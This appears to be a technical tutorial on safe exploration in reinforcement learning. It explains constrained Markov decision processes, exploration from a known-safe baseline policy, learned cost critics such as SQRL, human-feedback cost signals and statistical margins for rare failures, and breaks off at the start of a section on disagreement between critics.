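# Learning a safety cost function from interaction while exploring from a known-safe baseline policy

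## The problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training changes the policy to increase total reward. The agent learns what an action does mainly by taking it, so it will take some bad actions, and in the physical world these can break a robot or injure somebody. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn while limiting such harm. One family of methods starts with a policy already known to be safe. The agent estimates from experience how much harm each action leads to, and departs from the safe policy only as far as the estimates justify.

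### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent can restart a video game after a fatal mistake, but a car that has crashed cannot make up for it by driving well afterwards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. In reinforcement learning, this assumption is usually ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy leads to any other state. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them reasonably well. A robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own after crashing. Moldovan and Abbeel proposed restricting the agent to policies from which, whenever someone recalls it, a return policy brings it back to its starting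 state with at least a chosen probability.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) devoted a section of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to safe exploration and brought the problem to a wider audience. They observed that common exploration rules do not account for danger. One rule picks a random action now and then, and another treats every unexplored action as promising until experience shows otherwise. Engineers can hard-code an escape manoeuvre for a helicopter that comes too near the ground, but this works only when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Two of the alternatives they sketched anticipate later methods. First, demonstrations could supply a baseline policy, with a limit on how far exploration strays from it. Second, given a trusted policy and a model of the environment, the agent could take only actions from which the trusted policy can recover,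 so a dive towards the ground is acceptable if the trusted policy can still pull out. They described each idea in a paragraph, without algorithms or proofs. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) then included safe exploration in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a suite of small test environments.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) strengthens this worry by studying agents whose performance approaches the best possible in any environment. Such an agent must try everything infinitely often unless the environment gives it near-maximal reward forever. Every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, therefore either happens eventually or becomes inaccessible to the agent, so the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

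### What an agent cannot promise from nothing

Suppose an agent must open one of two doors. In one possible world, the left door leads out and the right door opens onto a drop; in the other, the doors are swapped. The agent cannot observe which world it is in, so it opens the left door with the same probability $q$ in both. It falls with probability $1-q$ in the first world and $q$ in the second, and at least one of these probabilities is one half or more. With ten doors and only one safe, there is some world in which it falls with probability at least nine tenths. A better algorithm does not help, because there are no data before the first episode.

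Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) state in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* that an agent that starts with no information about the system cannot ensure, with high probability, that it will never violate its safety constraint while exploring. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the problem hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying actions directly, because any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster.

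Researchers have relaxed different parts of the problem to make it solvable. One option is to accept some damage at the start. The method in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) uses a signal that reports each violation to identify every unsafe pair of state and action in finite expected time, but the agent incurs violations until then. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent query a mentor. They prove that even with a mentor, in general, any algorithm either keeps querying constantly or, in the worst case, is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Their positive result assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense and that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations.

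A third option is to give the agent some safety knowledge before it starts. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated rover starts with a set of states known to be safe and cautiously extends its map from there. The methods covered here start with a whole policy instead. Liu, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) that an agent with a known safe policy can achieve zero violation with high probability. Such results assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy from the outset, is reset periodically, and observes the safety costs, as Plaut and colleagues note when comparing them with their own. A corridor with a drop behind one door doesn't meet any of these conditions by itself, so someone has to arrange them.

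### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It describes step-by-step decisions with two separate scores, a reward to maximise and a cost to keep under a limit. It has states $s$, actions $a$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent learns in episodes of $H$ steps and starts afresh after each episode. Each step yields a reward $r(s,a)$ and an immediate cost $c(s,a)$, the harm recorded at that step, for example 1 when a robot falls and 0 otherwise.

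A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected total cost per episode is

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h, a_h)\Big],$$

where the average runs over chance in the starting state, in the policy and in the environment. $J_r(\pi)$ is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. The safety budget $d$ is the highest expected total cost allowed in an episode, and the agent's task is to maximise $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le d$. Some authors multiply the cost at step $h$ by $\gamma^h$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later harm counts for less.

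Keeping cost separate from reward avoids having to choose how large a penalty for harm to subtract from the reward. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a humanoid robot. A penalised reward matched their constrained method when they weighted the penalty well, but the right weight varied a great deal from task to task, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. People can choose a cost budget, such as "at most one fall in ten episodes", before training starts because they know what it means.

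The expected future cost is the total cost expected from a given point onward if a named policy acts from then on. From a state it is $V_c^\pi(s)$. From a state in which the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$, it is

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_c^\pi(s').$$

(With a fixed episode length, the state includes the number of steps left.) A cost critic, which many papers call a safety critic, is a learned function that predicts this quantity.

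The baseline policy $\pi_0$ is the policy assumed safe before learning starts. It may be a set of rules or a controller already in service, and nothing requires it to earn much reward. Papers also call it the backup, prior, default or behaviour policy. The learner is the policy in training. The slack is the part of the budget that the baseline leaves unused,

$$\kappa = d - J_c(\pi_0),$$

and it is what pays for exploration. If the baseline already spends the whole budget, an agent that knows nothing else has no room to try anything. Regret measures how much reward the agent forgoes while learning: it is the sum, over all episodes so far, of the difference between $J_r$ for the best policy within the budget and $J_r$ for the policy the agent actually used.

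### A detour and a shortcut

Suppose a robot has to get from a start to a goal. It can take a detour without risk, or a shortcut past a ledge, where it must choose how to step. At the ledge, the baseline's careful step ends in a fall with probability 0.05, and the learner's faster step does so with probability 0.2. A fall costs 1 and ends the episode, nothing else has a cost, and the budget is $d = 0.1$. Because the robot can fall at most once per episode, its expected total cost equals its probability of falling.

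The baseline takes the detour, so $J_c(\pi_0) = 0$ and the slack is 0.1. It also specifies an action for the ledge, although following it never leads there. If the robot always takes the shortcut, its expected cost is 0.05 when it always steps carefully, which is within the budget, and 0.2 when it always steps fast, which is twice the budget. It can also mix the two on the shortcut and stay within the budget by stepping fast with probability at most one third, since $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.05 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.2 = 0.1$. We assume that crossing the ledge in either manner earns more reward on average than the detour, falls included, since otherwise there would be no reason to leave the baseline.

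The slack also lets an agent explore something it knows nothing about. Suppose there is a third, unmapped route. The robot could try it in one episode out of ten, chosen at random, and follow the baseline in the rest. Even if the unmapped route always ended in a fall, the expected cost per episode would be 0.1. The definition allows this, which shows how much harm an expected-cost budget can permit.

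### Three things that may be unknown

Authors who write that an agent does not know what is dangerous may mean that it does not know the immediate cost, the transition probabilities, or the expected future cost. The immediate cost is unknown if the agent cannot tell which states and actions do harm until it has recorded some harmful ones. The transition probabilities are unknown if the agent cannot tell where an action leads. For example, the robot may know that a fall has a cost of 1 but not how often a fast step ends in a fall. The expected future cost is determined by the immediate cost, the transition probabilities and a policy, and the agent needs it to decide what to do.

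In the example, choosing the shortcut and choosing the detour both have an immediate cost of 0, so an agent that looked only at immediate costs couldn't tell them apart. The expected future cost of the shortcut is 0.05 if the baseline acts at the ledge and 0.2 if the learner does. We therefore can't say how dangerous the shortcut is without specifying the policy that acts afterwards. Moldovan and Abbeel made the same point with a small decision process in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same first action in the same state. Because that action can't be labeled safe or unsafe by itself, they concluded that safety is a property of policies.

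The published guarantees differ in which of these quantities they assume are known. Huang and colleagues give the agent the cost function and leave the transitions unknown. Liu and colleagues treat reward, cost and transitions as unknown, and the agent receives noisy readings of reward and cost after each action. They also describe an earlier algorithm for which the transitions were known but the costs were not. The distinction matters in practice because some unknowns take more data to learn than others. If the cost signal is free of noise, one fall is enough to learn that falls cost 1. Learning how often careful steps fail takes many crossings, and a run of 20 careful crossings contains no falls with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent.

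### Four promises under one name

"Safe" can refer to at least four guarantees about the agent's behaviour. Each needs its own name because a policy can meet one while violating another.

- **Expected cost within budget:** $J_c(\pi) \le d$. This concerns an average over many possible episodes.
- **Bounded probability of failure:** the chance of entering any dangerous state during an episode is at most some figure $p$.
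- **No dangerous state ever entered:** the chance of entering one is zero.
- **No worse than the baseline:** $J_r(\pi) \ge J_r(\pi_0)$, usually with a small allowance. Conservative bandits, a family of one-step decision problems that Liu and colleagues mention, require cumulative reward to stay above a fixed percentage of the baseline's.

With $d = p = 0.1$, four policies for the robot compare as follows.

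| Policy | Chance of falling | Expected cost within budget | Bounded probability of failure | No dangerous state entered | No worse than baseline in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour (baseline) | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shortcut, careful step | 0.05 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Shortcut, fast step | 0.2 | no | no | no | yes |
| Wait at the start | 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The fast crossing earns more reward than the baseline but violates every guarantee about harm. A performance guarantee protects people only if the performance measure includes the harm they care about.

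The columns for expected cost and probability of failure agree here only because a robot can fall just once. They could differ if the drop were replaced with a forbidden zone in which each step costs 1. A policy that enters the zone with probability 0.05 and then stays for ten steps would have a probability of failure of 0.05, which is within the limit, but an expected cost of 0.5, which is five times the budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of at least one visit to an unsafe state never exceeds the expected number of visits. A budget on the expected number of visits therefore also caps the probability of failure, though it is somewhat stricter than limiting that probability directly.

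That argument depends on how the designer sets the costs. If scraping a wall is dangerous but has a cost of only 0.1, a policy that scrapes the wall once per episode meets a budget of 0.1 even though it fails every time. Discounting also weakens the guarantee, because later failures count for less. Mestres and colleagues derive a formula for this effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of 100 steps, a constraint meant to hold failures to 0.1 guarantees only about 0.17. They still used discounting because training worked better in practice, and they note that a tighter constraint restores the intended 0.1.

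A requirement never to enter a dangerous state is harder to meet than either. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that the policy must then stay inside the safe region at every step, whatever happens by chance. In the example, this rules out the ledge entirely, even with the careful step. In many real systems every action carries some tiny risk, so no policy can meet the requirement, which is why Moldovan and Abbeel settled for a probabilistic guarantee.

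Whichever promise an algorithm makes, it may hold during training or only once training is over. Wachi and colleagues record the difference for the algorithms they survey, and most of those that constrain expected cumulative cost through live interaction come with no proof of safety during training. For an agent that learns in the real world this is the period that counts. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, make the requirement explicit: poor reward is tolerable while the agent learns, but the cost constraint must hold in every episode. Liu and colleagues write the same demand as

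$$\Pr\big(J_c(\pi_k) \le d \ \text{ for every episode } k = 1, \dots, K\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$ and $\delta$ is a small chance that the guarantee fails altogether.

This formula involves chance at two levels. The outer probability concerns whether misleading data leads the agent to choose a policy that exceeds the budget. Inside it, $J_c$ is an average, so an agent can satisfy the formula and still do harm. A robot that crosses the ledge carefully in 100 successive episodes commits what these papers call zero constraint violations, because its expected cost of 0.05 is below the budget of 0.1 every time. It should also expect about five falls, and its chance of avoiding them all is roughly 0.6 per cent. If a fall damages the robot beyond repair, the first one ends the learning, and the remaining episodes covered by the guarantee never take place.

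## Estimating the danger of a state from experience

To stay within a cost budget, an agent must estimate how much cost to expect from each choice. It does this from a log that records the state $s_h$, the action $a_h$, the immediate cost $c_h$, the reward and the next state $s_{h+1}$ at every step $h$. Most entries have a cost of 0, including the one in which the robot turns onto the shortcut, so an estimation method has to attribute the cost of a fall to the earlier choices that led to it.

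### Risk as an expected total

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, studied processes with error states, which are dangerous states that end the episode. They defined the risk of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as the probability of ending in one:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = \Pr\big(\text{the episode enters an error state} \mid \text{it starts in } s \text{ and follows } \pi\big).$$

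One of Geibel and Wysotzki's examples is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. They wanted the operator to be able to set a limit on the probability of an explosion. If a large penalty for explosions were subtracted from the plant's yield, an agent would learn to avoid them, but the operator would not know how likely one was.

Risk can be expressed as an expected total cost if each episode incurs a single cost of 1 when it ends in an error state and no cost otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total cost $V_c^\pi(s)$ from state $s$ under policy $\pi$ then equals the probability of failure $\rho^\pi(s)$. The standard methods for estimating expected total reward can therefore also estimate risk.

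### Averaging over whole episodes

The simplest of these methods is Monte Carlo estimation. It adds up the costs that followed each visit to a state and averages the sums. If $n$ episodes under policy $\pi$ passed through $s$, and episode $i$ first reached it at step $h_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V_c^\pi(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i, \qquad G_i = \sum_{h=h_i}^{H} c_h^{(i)}.$$

Suppose the robot steps carefully across the ledge in 200 episodes and falls in 10 of them. The estimated danger of the ledge is $10/200 = 0.05$, with a standard error of about 0.015, so the true value is plausibly between 0.02 and 0.08.

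Monte Carlo estimation needs no model of the environment, and it is correct on average for the policy that produced the episodes. However, it uses data inefficiently. The agent has to wait for each episode to end, and each episode informs only the estimates for states it passed through. Every total is also affected by chance in all the later steps. When the policy changes, the old totals still describe the previous policy.

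### Building one estimate from the next

The Bellman equation restates the definition of $Q_c^\pi$ with the same function on both sides:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_c^\pi(s',a')\,\big],$$

where $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ chooses in the next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is 1 if there is no discounting. An agent can turn this into a learning rule. After each recorded step it moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the cost it just saw plus its current estimate for the next step:

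$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,c + \gamma\,\hat Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

If the episode has ended, the last term is zero.

The effect of a fall spreads backwards by one step per visit. If every estimate starts at 0, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the robot's first fall from the ledge raises its estimate for the careful step to 0.1 and leaves its estimate for turning onto the shortcut at 0. The next time the robot turns onto the shortcut, the target is 0.1, so the estimate for the turn rises to 0.01 even if the robot then crosses without falling.

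This rule lets the agent combine experience from different episodes. Suppose a new path opens to the ledge, which the robot has already crossed 200 times. A single walk along the new path gives a target of about 0.05, because the ledge already has an estimate. Monte Carlo estimation would need many trips along the new path to reach that figure. But if the estimate for the ledge is wrong, the estimates for every route to it will be wrong too.

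The rule also requires the recorded state to contain everything that affects future cost. Geibel and Wysotzki faced this problem when they trained an agent to control the outflow of a tank over 16 time steps, with an error if the level left its permitted range. An agent that records only the time cannot tell whether the tank is nearly full. If it also records that it has kept the outflow shut, it can infer that the risk is higher. Geibel and Wysotzki compared a controller that observed the tank level with one that observed only its own past actions. The highest probability of staying in range was 1.0 for the first and 0.99 on average for the second.

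A table of estimates works only when there are few states. For a robot with continuous joint angles, the cost critic is usually a neural network $Q_\phi$, and training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to reduce the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\phi(s,a) - c - \gamma\,Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a')\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is an older copy of the parameters, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. Geibel and Wysotzki warned that such training is not guaranteed to converge in general, and that their method gives no guarantee of performance in advance. They did check each learned policy afterwards by running it 1,000 times on the simpler version of the tank problem, which gave Monte Carlo estimates to check the Bellman estimates against.

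### Who acts next

The estimate depends on which policy chooses the next action $a'$ in the Bellman equation. For the shortcut, it settles at 0.05 if the baseline takes over at the ledge, or at 0.2 if the learner continues.

A method that lets the learner take one action and can then hand control to the baseline needs the baseline's value, $Q_c^{\pi_0}$, to judge whether the baseline could still keep the robot safe after that action. A method that lets the learner run whole episodes and limits their expected cost needs the learner's own value, $Q_c^{\pi}$. With a limit of 0.1, if a method approves the shortcut based on the baseline's value of 0.05 but then lets the learner cross, the expected cost is twice the limit. If a method rejects the shortcut based on the learner's value of 0.2, even though the baseline would have taken over, it loses reward without improving safety.

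The baseline's figure is easier to learn than the learner's because the baseline doesn't change, so all the data can go towards one fixed target. The learner's figure changes with every policy update. Old records are still useful for estimating it, because a recorded step shows how the environment responded to an action, whichever policy chose it. The agent can keep $s$, $a$, $c$ and $s'$ from an old record and draw $a'$ from the current policy. It can't do this with a Monte Carlo total, which already includes the costs of the old policy's later actions.

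### A critic trained in advance

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a cost critic on one task and used it to protect learning on another. Their method, SQRL, learns about safety only from a flag that marks failures, such as a robot falling, and each failure ends the episode. The agent first pre-trains on an easier task where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator. It then fine-tunes on the real task, using the critic to screen its actions. The agent samples several actions, discards those whose predicted risk of failure is above a threshold $\epsilon$, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

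The researchers had to choose which policy the critic should assume for future actions. Pre-training data include the nearly random behaviour of the untrained agent, which often leads to failure even after a safe action, so a critic fitted to all of the data could be too pessimistic. They therefore defined the critic for the screened policy, meaning the learner's policy with the critic's own rejections applied. Because this definition is circular, the critic wrongly rejected most safe actions early in training, when it predicted that most actions would fail. In practice, the researchers collected the critic's training episodes with the screened policy but drew the next action in the Bellman target from the unscreened one. The critic's estimates therefore describe a different policy from the one that acts during fine-tuning. If the screening works, this mismatch makes the estimates of danger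 too high.

They tested SQRL on three simulated problems. One resembles the ledge: an agent can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. In the second, a four-legged robot pre-trained to run at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to reach 0.4. In the third, a robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had in pre-training. During fine-tuning, the agent at the bridge fell into the lava in about 1 per cent of attempts. The four-legged robot fell about 5 per cent of the time, and roughly three times as often when it used the same learning algorithm without a critic. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, although the algorithm without a critic did better at the task itself. The threshold $\epsilon$ also controlled how much risk the agent took. The agent walked round the lava when $\epsilon$ was 0.05 and crossed between the pits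 when it was 0.2.

These figures count only failures in fine-tuning, so they leave out the failures the critic learned from. The critic also discounts future failures, so its output is not quite a probability of failure. By default, Srinivasan and colleagues used a discount of 0.7 per step and set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. A fall that is certain to happen seven steps later then counts as $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$, which passes the test. The predicted risk will rise as the fall gets closer, and the agent checks it at each step, but this helps only if the robot can still recover when the risk exceeds $\epsilon$.

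Srinivasan and colleagues also proved that every policy used in fine-tuning stays below the threshold, under assumptions that they did not impose in their experiments. The critic must be exact, the pre-training data must cover all the states and actions that come up later, and any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with probability greater than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the theorem therefore does not cover small risks such as that of the careful step at the ledge, which fails 5 per cent of the time.

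### A critic trained alongside the policy

Many later methods skip pre-training and train the critic and the learner together. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, do this with a Bellman target that averages over the learner's possible next actions, so their critic estimates the learner's own future cost. At each step they add this estimate to the cost already incurred in the episode, which gives a projected total $x$. They then multiply the reward by a weight

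$$f(x) = \frac{b^{d}}{b^{d}-1}\big(1 - b^{\,x-d}\big),$$

where $d$ is the safety budget and $b$ sets how sharply the weight falls. With their values of $b = 3$ and $d = 25$, the weight is about 0.89 at a projected total of 23, zero at 25 and $-2$ at 26. The learner therefore keeps most of its reward until it gets close to the budget, and beyond that point a positive reward becomes a penalty.

Tests of the method used six simulated navigation tasks, with 10 million steps of training and three runs per task. The method's average cost per episode settled close to the budget of 25. Two of the four comparison methods also stayed near the budget but earned less reward, while the other two went well over it.

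The method does not protect the agent during early learning, and it has no baseline to fall back on. The critic is inaccurate at first and can penalise harmless actions, so Zhang and Guo start with a looser budget of 50 and lower it to 25 over the first 1.5 million steps. Without the looser budget, the learner earned less reward on the two tasks where they tested the change. They also add a term to the critic's training that pulls its estimates towards zero, to stop it overestimating risk. That may suit a simulator, but an agent that has to be safe from its first episode needs a critic that errs towards overestimating risk.

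Discounting also lowers the projected total. Their episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and their discount factor is 0.99. A policy that averages a cost of 0.025 per step accumulates a cost of 25 over a full episode, but a perfectly accurate critic would predict only about 2.5 at the start. The penalty takes effect later, once the recorded costs have built up.

### Where the cost signal comes from

All of these methods need someone or something to supply the cost. A graded cost can rise as the robot gets closer to harm, so the robot can learn from near misses. A binary failure flag carries less information, since a robot that wobbles on a ledge and one that crosses steadily both get a 0. But a flag is much easier to specify. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell that a robot has fallen but hard to list in advance all the conditions that lead to a fall.

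*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes a way to get some of the benefit of a graded cost from a binary one. A language model takes written descriptions of the safety rule and the robot's observations and writes a function that returns 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The model is prompted to be somewhat conservative and may mark situations close to a violation as unsafe. Near misses are more common than violations, so the agent has more examples of danger to learn from. The resulting estimates are of the chance of coming close to a violation, which is higher than the chance of a violation.

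People can also label behaviour directly. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch a robot and stop it whenever it became unsafe. They saved the state at each stop and drew a region around these error states, based on distance to the nearest one. They set the region's size with conformal prediction, which ranks the distances. If a future error state comes from the same source as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. The region can therefore include a new error state with a chosen probability, even when there are few examples. With 25 recorded errors, the lowest miss rate that can be chosen this way is 1 in 26. They used the method to make a quadcopter's controller more cautious, and tested it in 30 flights across six navigation tasks.

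Their guarantee limits how often the robot becomes unsafe without a warning. Unlike a cost critic, it doesn't estimate how likely harm is once the warning sounds. A region that covered every state would never miss an error, but it would be useless. The guarantee also applies only to the policy that the person watched, so a learner that goes to new places may fail in ways unlike the recorded errors.

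Other recent methods use judgements of longer stretches of behaviour. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) replaces recorded costs with labels of safe or unsafe behaviour, and rewards with people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), evaluators judge whether a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode, is harmful, and compare pairs of trajectories for harmlessness. A label on a whole trajectory doesn't show which step caused the harm. An agent can average such labels over episodes, but it needs a cost for each step to apply the Bellman rule.

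*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) fits a cost model to preferences collected beforehand and refines it with a small number of labels during training. In its robot and driving experiments, a program generated the preferences from the true costs, so those results provide little evidence of how well the method handles people who disagree or make mistakes. Its language experiments, however, used human labels.

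*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) obtains a safety guarantee for the training period from human judgements alone. Several evaluators say whether a trajectory is harmless. The method assumes a known formula relating the probability of a "harmless" answer to the trajectory's distance from the safety limit. Under the common logistic formula, a trajectory that 73 per cent of evaluators call harmless is $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$ unit inside the limit. Averaging these distances over many trajectories gives an estimate of the policy's safety margin. The method lowers that estimate to allow for error and keeps each policy step small enough not to use up the margin.

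The method starts from a policy already known to satisfy the limits by a margin. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the method runs during training stays within the limits, including the slightly altered policies it tries in order to find improvements. The guarantee requires very many human judgements. The leading term in their bound grows as $\varepsilon^{-8}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall from the best safe policy, so halving the shortfall multiplies the number of judgements by 256. The limits apply to averages, so individual trajectories can still be harmful.

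### Failures are rare

A good policy seldom fails, which makes its failure rate hard to measure. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Three hundred episodes without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Supporting a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial shows no side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula and warns against concluding from limited data that a treatment is harmless.

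At the ledge, 20 clean crossings would show only that the careful step fails less than 14 per cent of the time, which isn't enough for a budget of 0.1. The robot would need 29 clean crossings to show that the step fails less than 10 per cent of the time. Since the careful step actually fails 5 per cent of the time, the chance of 29 clean crossings is only about 23 per cent. If the robot falls once, it needs 46 crossings in total to show this.

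The rule applies to one policy under fixed conditions. Three hundred clean episodes from the baseline do not bound the learner's failure rate, and each change to the learner restarts the count unless the agent can reuse old data. The count for a single state can also be much smaller than the count for the policy. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* discusses the rule of three in drug safety and notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. The states of a decision process are like subgroups, so if only 10 of the 300 episodes passed through a certain state, the bound for that state is 26 per cent.

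A cost critic trained in the ordinary way doesn't capture this uncertainty. Its estimate is close to 0 whether a state has had 10 visits with no observed cost or 10,000. Some methods therefore deliberately raise the estimate where there are few data.

### States the baseline never visits

More episodes help with rare failures, but not with dangers the baseline never goes near. The robot's baseline always takes the detour, so its records contain no visits to the ledge, however many episodes it runs. This gap, called the coverage problem, gets worse as the baseline gets safer, because a safer policy provides fewer examples of hazards.

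The critic still returns a number for the ledge. In a table, this is the initial value the designer chose, and if that was 0, the ledge looks as safe as the detour. A neural network extrapolates from the states it was trained on, and its output at the ledge may be too high or too low. If the robot then applies the Bellman rule to the shortcut, it passes this unsupported value back to the starting point, where it chooses a route.

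Srinivasan and colleagues dealt with the problem by letting the agent fail during pre-training. They used a learning algorithm that rewards varied behaviour and favoured actions with a predicted risk just below the threshold, so that the critic would learn where the boundary lay. This works if there is a safe place to practise that resembles the real task closely enough. They list queries outside the training data as future work.

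An agent without a practice area has to use its slack to get coverage. With a slack of 0.1, the robot can try the unmapped route in one episode out of ten. The other nine follow the baseline and add nothing to the estimate of the route's failure rate. Showing that this rate is below 10 per cent takes 29 clean trips, which means about 290 episodes, or about 460 if the robot falls once along the way.

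## Making the cost estimate err on the side of caution

Cost estimates that are right on average can still lead an agent into danger, because the agent tends to choose actions whose risk was underestimated. Suppose a robot knows ten ways to cross a ledge, each with a 0.2 probability of a fall, which is twice the budget of 0.1. It tries each way ten times and uses the fraction of falls as an unbiased estimate of the risk. Each way has about a 38 per cent chance of producing at most one fall, which would put its estimate within the budget. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is about 99 per cent, so the robot will almost certainly choose a way that appears to meet the budget but has a true risk of 0.2.

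Training a policy against a cost critic systematically leads to underestimated costs. Many methods train the learner to maximise $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$, the predicted reward minus a multiple of the predicted cost, and raise the multiplier $\lambda$ while costs are over budget. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) point out in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* that this objective favours actions whose reward the critics overestimate and whose cost they underestimate. The Bellman target then uses the estimates for those actions, so the errors spread to earlier states.

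If the critic underestimates the risk of an action, the learner tries it and falls, and the critic raises its estimate. But if the critic overestimates the risk, the learner avoids the action and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Pessimistic estimates therefore reduce both harm and reward, and some of that reward may be lost for good.

### A margin that shrinks with experience

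The most direct correction adds a margin that depends on how often the agent has tried an action. Suppose the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ on $n$ independent occasions, and the total cost that followed always lay between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality states that the average falls short of the true mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the pessimistic estimate

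$$\tilde Q_c(s,a) = \hat Q_c(s,a) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n(s,a)}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.39 after 10 visits, 0.087 after 200 and 0.039 after 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many visits.

This margin covers one estimate chosen in advance. To guard against picking the luckiest of $M$ estimates, the designer can replace $\delta$ with $\delta/M$, which makes the margin hold for all $M$ at once. For the ten ways across the ledge, the margin after ten tries each becomes 0.51, so the robot rejects even a way with no failures. Because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm, the margin grows slowly with $M$. With 1,000 state-action pairs and 200 visits to each, it is 0.16, compared with 0.087 for a single estimate.

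However, Hoeffding's inequality requires more data than necessary when failures are rare. With 10 falls in 200 crossings, the careful step has a pessimistic estimate of 0.137, which exceeds a budget of 0.1. At the same rate of falling, the robot would need about 600 crossings to pass. The exact binomial calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.08 after the same 200 crossings, which is within the budget. Hoeffding's limit is higher because it allows for costs that vary as much as possible, whereas an outcome that is nearly always 0 varies little.

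A margin of this form can also limit the total number of failures during learning. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use one to prove that the number of failures in $T$ steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,T}$, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. If the excess risk at the $n$th visit to a state-action pair is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the total over $N$ visits is at most proportional to $2\sqrt{N}$, because $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{N} \le 2\sqrt{N}$. Adding this up over all pairs gives the bound. The result requires the designer to lower the permitted failure probability over time, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. In their experiments they kept it fixed, and their algorithm does not count visits.

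Counting visits would not work for a robot with continuous joint angles, because it almost never returns to exactly the same state. Nearly every count is 0 or 1, so the margin added to the cost estimate never shrinks. Such an agent needs some other measure of how much it can infer about a state from its data.

### Disagreement between critics

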